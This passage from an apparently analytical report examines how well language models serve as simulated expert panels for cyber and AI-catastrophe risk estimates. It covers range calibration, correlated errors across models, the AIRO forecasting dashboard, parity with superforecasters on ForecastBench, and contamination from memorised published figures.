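Coherence tests are also less useful for count parameters. The rules of probability tie the success rates of related attacks to each other, but they do not limit how many criminal groups there are. GPT-5.1's estimate of 27 groups and Opus 4.1's estimate of 175 could each be part of a coherent set of answers. An analyst can at least ask the model for the total number of attempts a year and compare it with the number of groups times the attempts per group. For Opus 4.1 at the highest level, the product of the medians is 157,500.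 If the model gave a total of 20,000, at least one of its three answers would be badly wrong.

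## Does a panel of simulated experts show how uncertain an estimate is?

A simulated panel usually makes an estimate look more certain than it is. Language models tend to give ranges that are too narrow, and personas that run on the same model agree partly because they make the same mistakes. Disagreement within a panel can help an analyst find the most uncertain parameters, but it doesn't measure how wrong the estimates might be.

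### Why the ranges matter

Rare large losses can make up much of the expected harm, so a risk model needs ranges that reflect the actual uncertainty as well as good best guesses. Suppose the median estimate of the annual damage from an attack is $10 million, with a 90% range from $1 million to $100 million. If the damage follows a log-normal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities, the expected damage is about $27 million, and the worst 5% of cases account for 40% of it.

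Now suppose the median stays the same but the range shrinks to between $3.3 million and $30 million. The expected damage falls to $12.5 million, and the chance that damage exceeds $100 million falls from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 3,500. A regulator who cares about losses of that size could reach the opposite decision.

In a simulated panel, both the panelists' individual ranges and the differences between panelists can be too small.

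### How often the ranges contain the answer

Lorenz and Fritz asked simulated panelists to predict hidden benchmark scores. Coverage, the share of true scores that fell inside the panelists' ranges, was 39 to 80%, depending on the benchmark. The panelists gave "plausibility ranges" with no fixed confidence level, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals.

Some of these misses may come from ignoring chance. An AI agent that solves 20% of tasks in the long run will often score 6 percentage points above or below that on a benchmark of only 40 tasks. A 90% range would therefore have to extend about 10 points in each direction even if the panelist knew the agent's true ability.

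Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, set a clearer target by asking 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search older news articles. The share of ranges that contained the true value varied from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 68.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI used, and 74.6% for GPT-5.1.

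Coverage was worse for large numbers. For answers between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained the truth more than 80% of the time, but for answers above 100,000 the figure was below 65% for most models and below 50% for several. This is a bad sign for count parameters such as the number of attacks a year, although the test did not include questions about criminals' behaviour.

The ranges were still informative, because all the models gave wider ranges on questions where their estimates were further from the truth. Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same developer. More reasoning helped some models but not all. It raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5 from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best with a medium amount.

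Asking a model for a higher confidence level may not produce a wider range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested small, inexpensive models on estimation puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true answer 63% of the time when it was asked for 90% ranges and 64% of the time when it was asked for 99% ranges. An analyst who asked such a model for 99% ranges to be cautious would therefore capture the true answer hardly more often.

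### Too little disagreement

In SaferAI's comparison on ransomware, the estimates from Claude's personas varied less, relative to their size, than those from the human experts. The personas also applied uncertainty less consistently, for both probability and count parameters. Murray and colleagues note that the lower variation could reflect genuine agreement or personas that were less diverse than real experts.

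The shape of the distributions suggests that the personas missed a pattern in the human experts' uncertainty. Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions of total risk to remove differences in their centre and width. The human experts' distribution was already skewed, and its tail grew heavier as the capability level rose, which makes sense because nobody has yet observed the most capable systems. Claude's distribution followed no clear pattern and showed the least uncertainty for the AI systems of 2025.

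Lorenz and Fritz measured how much of the disagreement comes from the personas and how much from the underlying language model. The table shows the average differences, in percentage points, in their replication of the ransomware study.

| | First round | After mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Even before the panelists saw each other's answers, the choice of model affected the estimates twice as much as the choice of persona. Mediation then removed about four fifths of the disagreement between personas but barely changed the gap between the two models. The final panel looked far more certain even though it had no new information about ransomware, since the summary contained only arguments that the same model had just written.

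The human experts also moved closer together after their discussion, but they started further apart. On another of Lorenz and Fritz's measures, disagreement fell from 0.73 to 0.55 in the human panel, from 0.49 to 0.19 in Opus 4.1's panel, and from 0.10 to 0.08 in GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1's personas disagreed much less in their first answers than the human experts did after their discussion.

The content of the personas has little effect on the average estimate. In the pilot study, switching to identical superforecasters moved GPT-5.1's estimates by 3.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 1.9 points, in opposite directions. Both shifts are small compared with the 16.6-point difference between the two human panels.

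Simulated survey respondents also vary too little, which *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes as a consistent finding in the field. In one dataset in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), the simulated answers typically had about half the standard deviation of the human answers, and they varied less than the human answers on 92% of the questions. On 28 questions, the model gave every simulated person the same answer.

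In *Beyond Averages* (2026), language models reproduced reasonably well how promotions changed Korean consumers' choice of instant noodles, but they did not reproduce the variation in how many packets people bought or the unusually large purchases. An LLM estimator with the same weakness would underestimate the chance of an unusually large number of attacks.

However, more varied answers do not necessarily give a better estimate of uncertainty. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), answers varied more when the prompts contained more information and when the researchers raised the temperature. An analyst could raise the temperature until a simulated panel varied as much as a human one, but the extra variation would be random noise, whereas human experts disagree partly because they know different things.

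### Why five personas are not five experts

Averaging several estimates helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Shared errors don't cancel. If *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is only as accurate as the average of

*n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

independent estimates. The formula follows from the variance of an average. With independent errors of variance *σ²*, that variance is *σ²/n*. Each pair of correlated errors adds to it, which gives *σ²*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same result for language models that vote on an answer.

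| Correlation between errors | 5 estimates | 20 estimates | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.8, five personas are worth about 1.2 independent experts, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1.25.

When personas share errors, the spread of their answers understates the uncertainty in their average. Suppose five personas each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the correlation between any two errors is 0.8. The shared part of the error moves all five answers together, so the standard deviation among the answers is only about 4.5 points. An analyst who treats the answers as independent would divide this by √5 and conclude that the average has a standard error of about 2 points, when it is actually about 9.2.

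Nobody can calculate *ρ* for the parameters of a risk model, because that would require the true values. On classification tasks with known answers, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten repeated ratings from one model are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. For the model with the highest correlation, doubling the ratings to twenty raised this number only from 1.116 to 1.123. Personas should vary more than exact repetitions, but the small differences Lorenz and Fritz found suggest that the gain is modest.

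### Do models from different developers make different mistakes?

Building the panel from several language models may help less than expected, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, which was no better than the best single model and well below the roughly 94% expected from independent models.

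Human annotators did better on Kohli's measure, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets. The comparison somewhat favours them, because the majority view of human annotators counted as the correct answer.

Using models from different developers still helps more than using different prompts. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports a correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same family and 0.34 between those of models from different families. By the formula above, five panelists from the same family would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and five from different families to 2.1.

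Using better models may not make a panel's errors more independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

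These studies concern classification, while estimating a risk parameter is closer to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That would make the three models equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

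The 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1 and the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered close to 50% on every question, with small independent variations, would have almost perfectly correlated errors because neither could predict the outcomes. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) has a similar problem. It estimates that five models are worth 1.6 independent evaluations, but its method counts all agreement as dependence, even when the models agree because they are right.

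*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports greater variety. Different models rarely gave similar answers to a security survey, even with the same expert personas and prompts, and repeated runs of one model overlapped only partly. But this measures agreement between answers, not between errors, and two models can give different answers that are both too low.

The effective number also does not reflect any bias that stays the same across questions, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. If every model underestimated every count by about 40%, their remaining errors could be independent, and the formula would count them as separate experts. Spiro's three models shared such a bias, overestimating the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

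### What the remedies can correct

The simplest remedy is to keep the first-round estimates and use their spread instead of the final one. This avoids the effect of mediation and takes no extra work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report from an expert workshop, recommends a structured process such as a Delphi study for simulated experts. An analyst can follow this advice and still take the uncertainty from the first round. But Lorenz and Fritz find that even a panel's first-round spread shows only where uncertainty is largest, not how large it is. It also cannot reveal an error that all the personas share.

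Using *several base models* can expose some of those errors. GPT-5.1's estimate of 27 ransomware groups looks much less certain next to Opus 4.1's 175. But treating 27 to 175 as a 90% range would be a mistake. If two models' errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the truth lies between their estimates only half the time. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.5, this falls to a third. For five models, the range from the lowest to the highest estimate would contain the truth 94% of the time with independent errors, but only 67% with that correlation. Any error shared by all the models would lower these figures further.

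Another option is to *widen the ranges using questions with known answers*. Epstein and colleagues do this with conformal prediction, which works as follows for a 90% range:

1. Ask the model for ranges on, say, 19 questions with known answers.
2. Measure how far each answer lies outside its range, with a negative value if it lies inside.
3. Sort these distances and take the 18th smallest, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18.
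4. Extend every new range by that distance at both ends.

For counts, it makes sense to measure the distance as a factor. If the 18th answer was twice the upper limit of its range, a range of 20 to 35 criminal groups would widen to 10 to 70. A 90% range needs at least nine test questions, and a 99% range needs at least 99. On the estimation puzzles, this method brought coverage close to the intended level for all the models tested.

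The guarantee holds only if the new questions resemble the test questions, as they would if both were drawn at random from the same pool. It also applies to the average over all questions, so ranges for probabilities could be too wide while those for counts remain too narrow. Since coverage falls for large numbers, an analyst should calibrate probabilities and counts separately. Widening a range does not move its centre, so it does not correct a tendency to give low best guesses.

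A test on SaferAI's hidden baseline values could also show how much to widen a model's ranges for baselines, although many of these values are themselves estimates. For uplift, the analyst would have to choose how much to widen the ranges without such a test.

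## Can language models forecast AI catastrophe directly?

Analysts can ask language models directly how likely an AI catastrophe is, instead of estimating each parameter separately. The best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. That record is weak support for a forecast about 2050, because questions about ordinary events barely test whether a forecaster can estimate small probabilities, and nobody can check the forecast for decades.

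### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people and AI systems predict events, launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of such forecasts. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute explains that AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with only one model per family. The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score. At launch, the four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Because they came from only two developers, they are more likely to share errors.

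AIRO runs weekly. According to the project's page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The published forecast is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

A catastrophe here is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe is one whose proximate cause is AI. The models give probabilities for periods from six months to the year 2100. They also forecast human disempowerment through AI, and the cumulative deaths, illness and economic damage from human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents. In a misalignment incident, an AI system causes harm by acting against its developers' intentions. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates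 each death with $2.2 million.

The table shows the forecasts from 10 September 2026 beside those of the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose human experts answered similar questions in May and June.

| | AI catastrophe, AIRO | AI catastrophe, LEAP experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
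| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

For 2050, the models' forecast of an AI catastrophe is three times the experts'. Their forecasts for other dangers are similar. Subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, though this is approximate because the figures are medians.

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a mean of about 5.3%. The middle two averaged 6%, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three models were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5 was far below them.

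The figures also imply an annual risk of 0.01% in the first year, then an average of about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, 0.29% from 2031 to 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. An analyst who needs an annual frequency for a risk model could start from these rates, but should calculate them separately for each language model, because the medians for different dates may come from different models.

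Some changes on the dashboard will not reflect changes in the world. For example, the median will rise if a newer model replaces Opus 5 and gives 7%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The models had no web access, and the question set no deadline. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the cheap end to 13.2% at the expensive end. Because AIRO always selects the most capable models, its forecasts could drift upwards for the same reason.

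A model's answers also vary by chance, and in Kauk's data, differences between runs of the same model and setting accounted for nearly half of the variation among single answers. Before interpreting a weekly change in AIRO's forecasts, an analyst would want to know how much they change when the same models answer twice on the same day.

### Forecasts that depend on AI progress

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. Each model first predicts the top ECI score six months ahead. On 10 September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a particular score. When each model assumed the 75th percentile of its own predictions for the score, the ensemble forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise a 0.47% risk to about 0.67%.

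In a risk model, the ECI score would be the capability indicator and 0.67% would be an entry in a conditional probability table. The analyst could also convert the factor into a slope. If the 75th percentile were 180 (an invented number), 4 extra points would multiply the risk by 1.42, or by about 1.09 per point. Once the actual score was available in March, the analyst could adjust the risk without asking the models again. Extending the slope much further would be unwise, because over 20 points it would multiply the risk almost sixfold, which the models did not forecast.

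Conditional forecasts can also expose contradictions. A score is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the two conditional risks should average to the unconditional risk. If a model gives a risk of 0.47% overall and 0.60% for a high score, it should give 0.34% for a low one.

Human panels have produced similar estimates. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2030 the figures were 0.08% and 1%. These gaps are much larger than AIRO's, but the scenarios also differ much more. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

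*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* provides estimates closer to what risk modelers need. It surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. In this report's terms, the baseline is 0.3% and the uplift is 1.2 percentage points. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

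Experts can also design the whole structure. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts for simplified Bayesian networks made of forecasting questions. Language models could then fill in the probabilities and update them as the earlier questions resolve.

None of these conditionals shows by itself that capability causes the risk. A high ECI score might only be a sign of something else that does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI developers are equally likely to be racing each other or proceeding with caution. A race gives a 75% chance of a high score and caution gives 25%. The risk of catastrophe is 0.86% in a race and 0.08% otherwise, *whatever the score turns out to be*. The overall risk is then 0.47%, and the risk given a high score is

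*0.75 × 0.86% + 0.25 × 0.08% ≈ 0.67%*

That is AIRO's factor of about 1.4, although the score has no effect on the risk. A government that held the score down but let the race continue would not make anyone safer.

Language models may also handle conditional questions poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, based on conversations with people at the institute, reports that a test about a year earlier found AI systems significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The people interviewed expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind the best human forecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

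### Parity with superforecasters

The institute trusts AIRO mainly because AI systems have done well on ForecastBench, its benchmark for predicting real events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who leads the institute, has spent decades testing forecasters this way. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly credentialed cold war analysts disagreed about fundamental matters, which raised the question of what made them experts.

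ForecastBench generates dataset questions automatically from statistics on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices, and takes market questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Epoch AI points out that the systems cannot have seen the answers in training, because the answers don't exist yet when the systems make their forecasts. This is an advantage over backtesting, in which researchers ask about past events and try to hide the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, casts doubt on claims of parity that rely on backtesting because information about the outcome often leaks in.

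In July 2026 the institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for the general public on the benchmark's accuracy scale, where higher is better.

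For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind entries, the figure was about 15%. The data are therefore insufficient to determine whether the systems and the superforecasters differ in accuracy. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it says becomes less reliable over time.

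Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects more strongly in *Not So Fast*. It says the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which are more accurate. It also complains that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, only require looking up data.

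Its best objection is that models may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price for market questions, and in an earlier test GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant had beaten the price it received, after adjusting for the number of forecasters who had tried (527). The superforecasters had not beaten it either, so this does not refute parity with them, but good scores on these questions may depend on traders' knowledge. AIRO's models have no equally informative price for a catastrophe in 2050, since few people would tie up money in such a bet.

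Other tests also suggest that the gap is small. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) describes a separate Metaculus competition in September 2026 in which AI systems took first, second and fifth place.

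However, most of the systems that succeeded in July are not ones that AIRO uses, and they answered different questions. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, combines forecasts from several models, and has another model analyse their reasoning. AIRO's models search the web, but each works alone. Language models without special adjustments scored just over 61 on the scale that Harford cites, slightly below the general public. The newest ones may do considerably better, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

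### Rare events and distant dates

Forecasting skill may carry over to new questions, because good forecasters look for comparable cases, weigh evidence and avoid overreacting to the news, and these habits also help with long-term questions. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But the superforecasters' accuracy also fell for more distant events, and the end of 2050 is about thirty times as far away as the events in that study.

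Benchmarks also barely test the small probabilities that matter for catastrophes. Suppose that one question in twenty concerns an event with a 0.5% chance, and a forecaster gives every such event a 5% chance. This error adds only about 0.0001 to the overall Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier post by the institute about ForecastBench, reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, a difference about 200 times as large as the effect of that error. A system could therefore match superforecasters on the benchmark and still overestimate the probability of every rare event by a factor of ten.

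Waiting for the outcome would not help much either, because a single outcome is weak evidence for choosing between two small probabilities. If someone in 2026 trusts the experts' 2% and the models' 6% equally, and no AI catastrophe has happened by the end of 2050, their confidence in the experts' figure should rise only from 50% to 51%.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.73%, while the specialists in AI risk put it at 5%. AIRO's 6% is much closer to the specialists' figure. The gap between AIRO and the superforecasters doesn't show that AIRO's figure is wrong, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2022 and the superforecasters might now give a higher number. But it matters to anyone who trusts AIRO because its models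 forecast like superforecasters.

Discussion did not resolve the disagreement. The institute notes in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that few participants changed their minds, even though it paid them for persuading others. It hopes to compare participants' accuracy on questions about 2024, 2030 and 2050, which would show directly whether short-term skill predicts long-term skill, but most of that evidence is still years away. In a later project, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together people concerned about AI, who typically put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics, who typically put it at 0.12%. Their estimates changed little after discussion.

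Smaller harms offer a better test of language models' forecasts. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. They gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. They also predicted that the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, nearly $21 billion in 2025, will reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The FBI publishes these figures every year, so researchers could soon see whether language models or human experts predict them better. If the models did well, that would support using them for cyber risk. It would be less relevant to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, which might come about in a completely different way.

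### Numbers without a validated method

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of such probabilities in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic.

One method is *induction* from similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they choose. People have suggested comparing human extinction through AI with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that neither comparison shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

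Another is *deduction* from a reliable theory. This works for asteroid impacts because they are purely physical events, but we have no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how societies will respond. That leaves *subjective judgment*, which may be no more than a guess. When Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026, they wrote that current estimates are still "not the result of a validated model or method".

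They worry about governments imposing burdens on people because of a number nobody can justify to them. For example, a government that restricts the open release of AI models should be able to explain why to the companies and users who lose out. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

The institute's case for AIRO partly answers this objection. The institute argues that existing estimates vary wildly, that the best AI systems have earned some trust through their forecasting record, and that an automated panel can update its forecasts as events change. It presents AIRO as a supplement to human elicitation. A forecasting record is better than an unsupported opinion, and choosing the models by a fixed rule prevents anyone from picking those with the most convenient answers. But the record covers events with plenty of comparable history, so it does not validate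 the method for the events Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

Their objection is weaker when a decision does not depend on the exact number. A tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people, so a 2% risk means 16 million expected deaths and a 6% risk means 48 million. If a safeguard is worth its cost at 2%, a government can adopt it without knowing whether the models or the experts are right. But if it is worth its cost only at 6%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and nobody can check that.

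AIRO's rationales and lists of sources partly provide the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor demand. But a reader can tell from them why one model gives 1.5% and another 7.5% only if the reasons account for the numbers, and in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study they mostly did not. A risk model with separate steps is easier to dispute, because a critic can challenge a particular probability and see how much the total changes. Analysts know the steps well enough to build such a model for ransomware, but for a loss of control over AI they would first have to agree on how it could happen.

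## Are the models estimating, or repeating published figures?

When a language model's estimate matches a published one, the model may have worked it out from the evidence or learned it from the publication. Lorenz and Fritz tested whether GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were repeating published estimates and found little sign of simple copying. Copying will be harder to rule out for newer models, because the expert estimates used to test the older models are now public, as are many of the older models' own estimates.

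### Four routes into an answer

A published number can reach a model's answer by four routes, and each one weakens a different kind of test.

| Route | Example | Test it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the training data | The Cybench leaderboard | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Expert estimate in the training data | The expert estimates in SaferAI's pilot study | Agreement with experts |
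| Page found by web search | An article about a survey of experts | Accuracy or agreement |
| Figure in the prompt | The baseline of 10 ransomware groups | Agreement close to the baseline |

For most steps of an attack, nobody has measured how much AI helps the attacker (the "uplift"), so a model cannot have memorised the true figure. But experts have published estimates of uplift, and a model may have learned those.

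### Benchmark scores from memory

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its developer gives for the end of its training data. The cutoff is September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for Opus 4.1. An early version of Cybench appeared in August 2024, so both models could have seen its first results. Lorenz and Fritz therefore asked them to state each agent's Cybench score from memory, without any other scores or descriptions. GPT-5.1 was wrong by 18.9 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1 by 13.4. In the full task, where the prompt included the other agents' scores, the average errors were 4.5 points for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 for Opus 4.1.

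Memory alone therefore can't explain the accuracy. Predicting each agent's score as the average of the other agents' scores gives an error of 20.0 points, hardly worse than GPT-5.1's answers from memory. Opus 4.1 did better than this average, but perhaps only because it had learned which AI models are strong.

The test does not rule out memorised scores that a model can reproduce only when given a cue. Developers train language models to continue text, so 19 rows of a 20-row table are a much better cue for the missing row than a bare question. A stricter test would change the visible scores, for instance by halving them. A model that reasons from the table should then roughly halve its estimate, while one that completes a memorised table would stay near the published score.

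Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the analysis using only the agents whose results appeared after each model's cutoff. The error rose from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus 4.1. Chance could explain both increases, but with only 11 agents for GPT-5.1 and 8 for Opus 4.1, the test could easily miss a moderate effect.

The comparison also understates the difference, because the averages of 4.5 and 4.9 cover all 20 agents, including the later ones. GPT-5.1's error is about 3.5 points on the earlier agents and 5.3 on the later ones, and Opus 4.1's is about 3.7 and 6.7. Remembering published scores would produce such a gap, but so would progress in AI, because later agents tend to score higher and a panel must then extrapolate beyond most of the scores available to it.

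BountyBench and CyberGym came out in May and June 2025, after both cutoffs, so the models are less likely to be repeating figures from them, though the cutoffs don't rule it out. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. The researchers concede that it might have guessed, because the press had discussed a visit in October. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also warns that the later stages of training may include data from after a model's stated cutoff.

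Paleka and colleagues recommend using a model's release date as the safe limit for what its training data could include. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. By that standard, both models' training data could include the first results from BountyBench and CyberGym, as well as SaferAI's pilot study of March 2025. Of the human studies, only the cyber report of December 2025 was certainly published too late to be included. The open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 came out after all three benchmarks, so Lorenz and Fritz do not treat their results as free of contamination.

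### Expert estimates from memory

In the pilot study, the Panel A experts' estimate fell from 42% for Network Tools to 39% for Unbreakable, although humans had needed three times as long to solve Unbreakable. A model that had memorised the published estimates would probably reproduce this dip. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 gave far higher estimates for Unbreakable than the experts did, so they were probably not repeating the published figures.

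The ice-sheet study is a weaker test because it dates from 2019, long before either model's cutoff. Lorenz and Fritz accept that they can't exclude contamination, but argue that projections to the year 2300 go well beyond what a model could plausibly have memorised. Nobody knows the actual sea level in 2300, but the experts' estimates of it were already in print, so a model could have memorised those. The better evidence against copying is that the models often disagreed with the experts, for example by almost half for 2050 on the high warming path. Where a model did come close to the experts, as Opus 4.1 did for 2300, the agreement is only weak evidence that it was estimating.

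Lorenz and Fritz needed human studies that had published each expert's estimates and had appeared after the models' training cutoffs. But publication also makes those estimates available for training later models, so the same comparison can become contaminated. A model with a cutoff in 2026 may have learned SaferAI's tables and Lorenz and Fritz's own paper, which prints every simulated panelist's ransom estimate and explains the misreading behind the low ones. If such a model interprets the ransom question correctly, it may understand the worksheet better than earlier models did, or it may have seen the explanation in training.

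This affects the most capable models most. Paleka and colleagues note that training cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, which leaves fewer events and studies that cannot be in a new model's training data. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, larger models also memorise more facts.

Telling models to disregard what they have learned only partly worked in one study. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to answer about 470 questions about events using only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before every model's training cutoff and others after all of the cutoffs. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, but 52% of the gap in their Brier scores remained. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33%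 on politics, perhaps because the press covers elections so heavily.

Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024, because the later questions might have been harder. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data reached roughly the end of that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, better than the 0.204 of GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions too recent for either model's training data, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage on the 2024 questions therefore probably came from outcomes in its training data.

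Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably show this. In the test with step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of reasoning models' traces did not mention later events, but these models had a larger gap than the others. If the same holds for estimates, an instruction to ignore existing figures might help with an obscure table about ransomware, but less with widely reported probabilities of human extinction.

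### Baselines in the prompt

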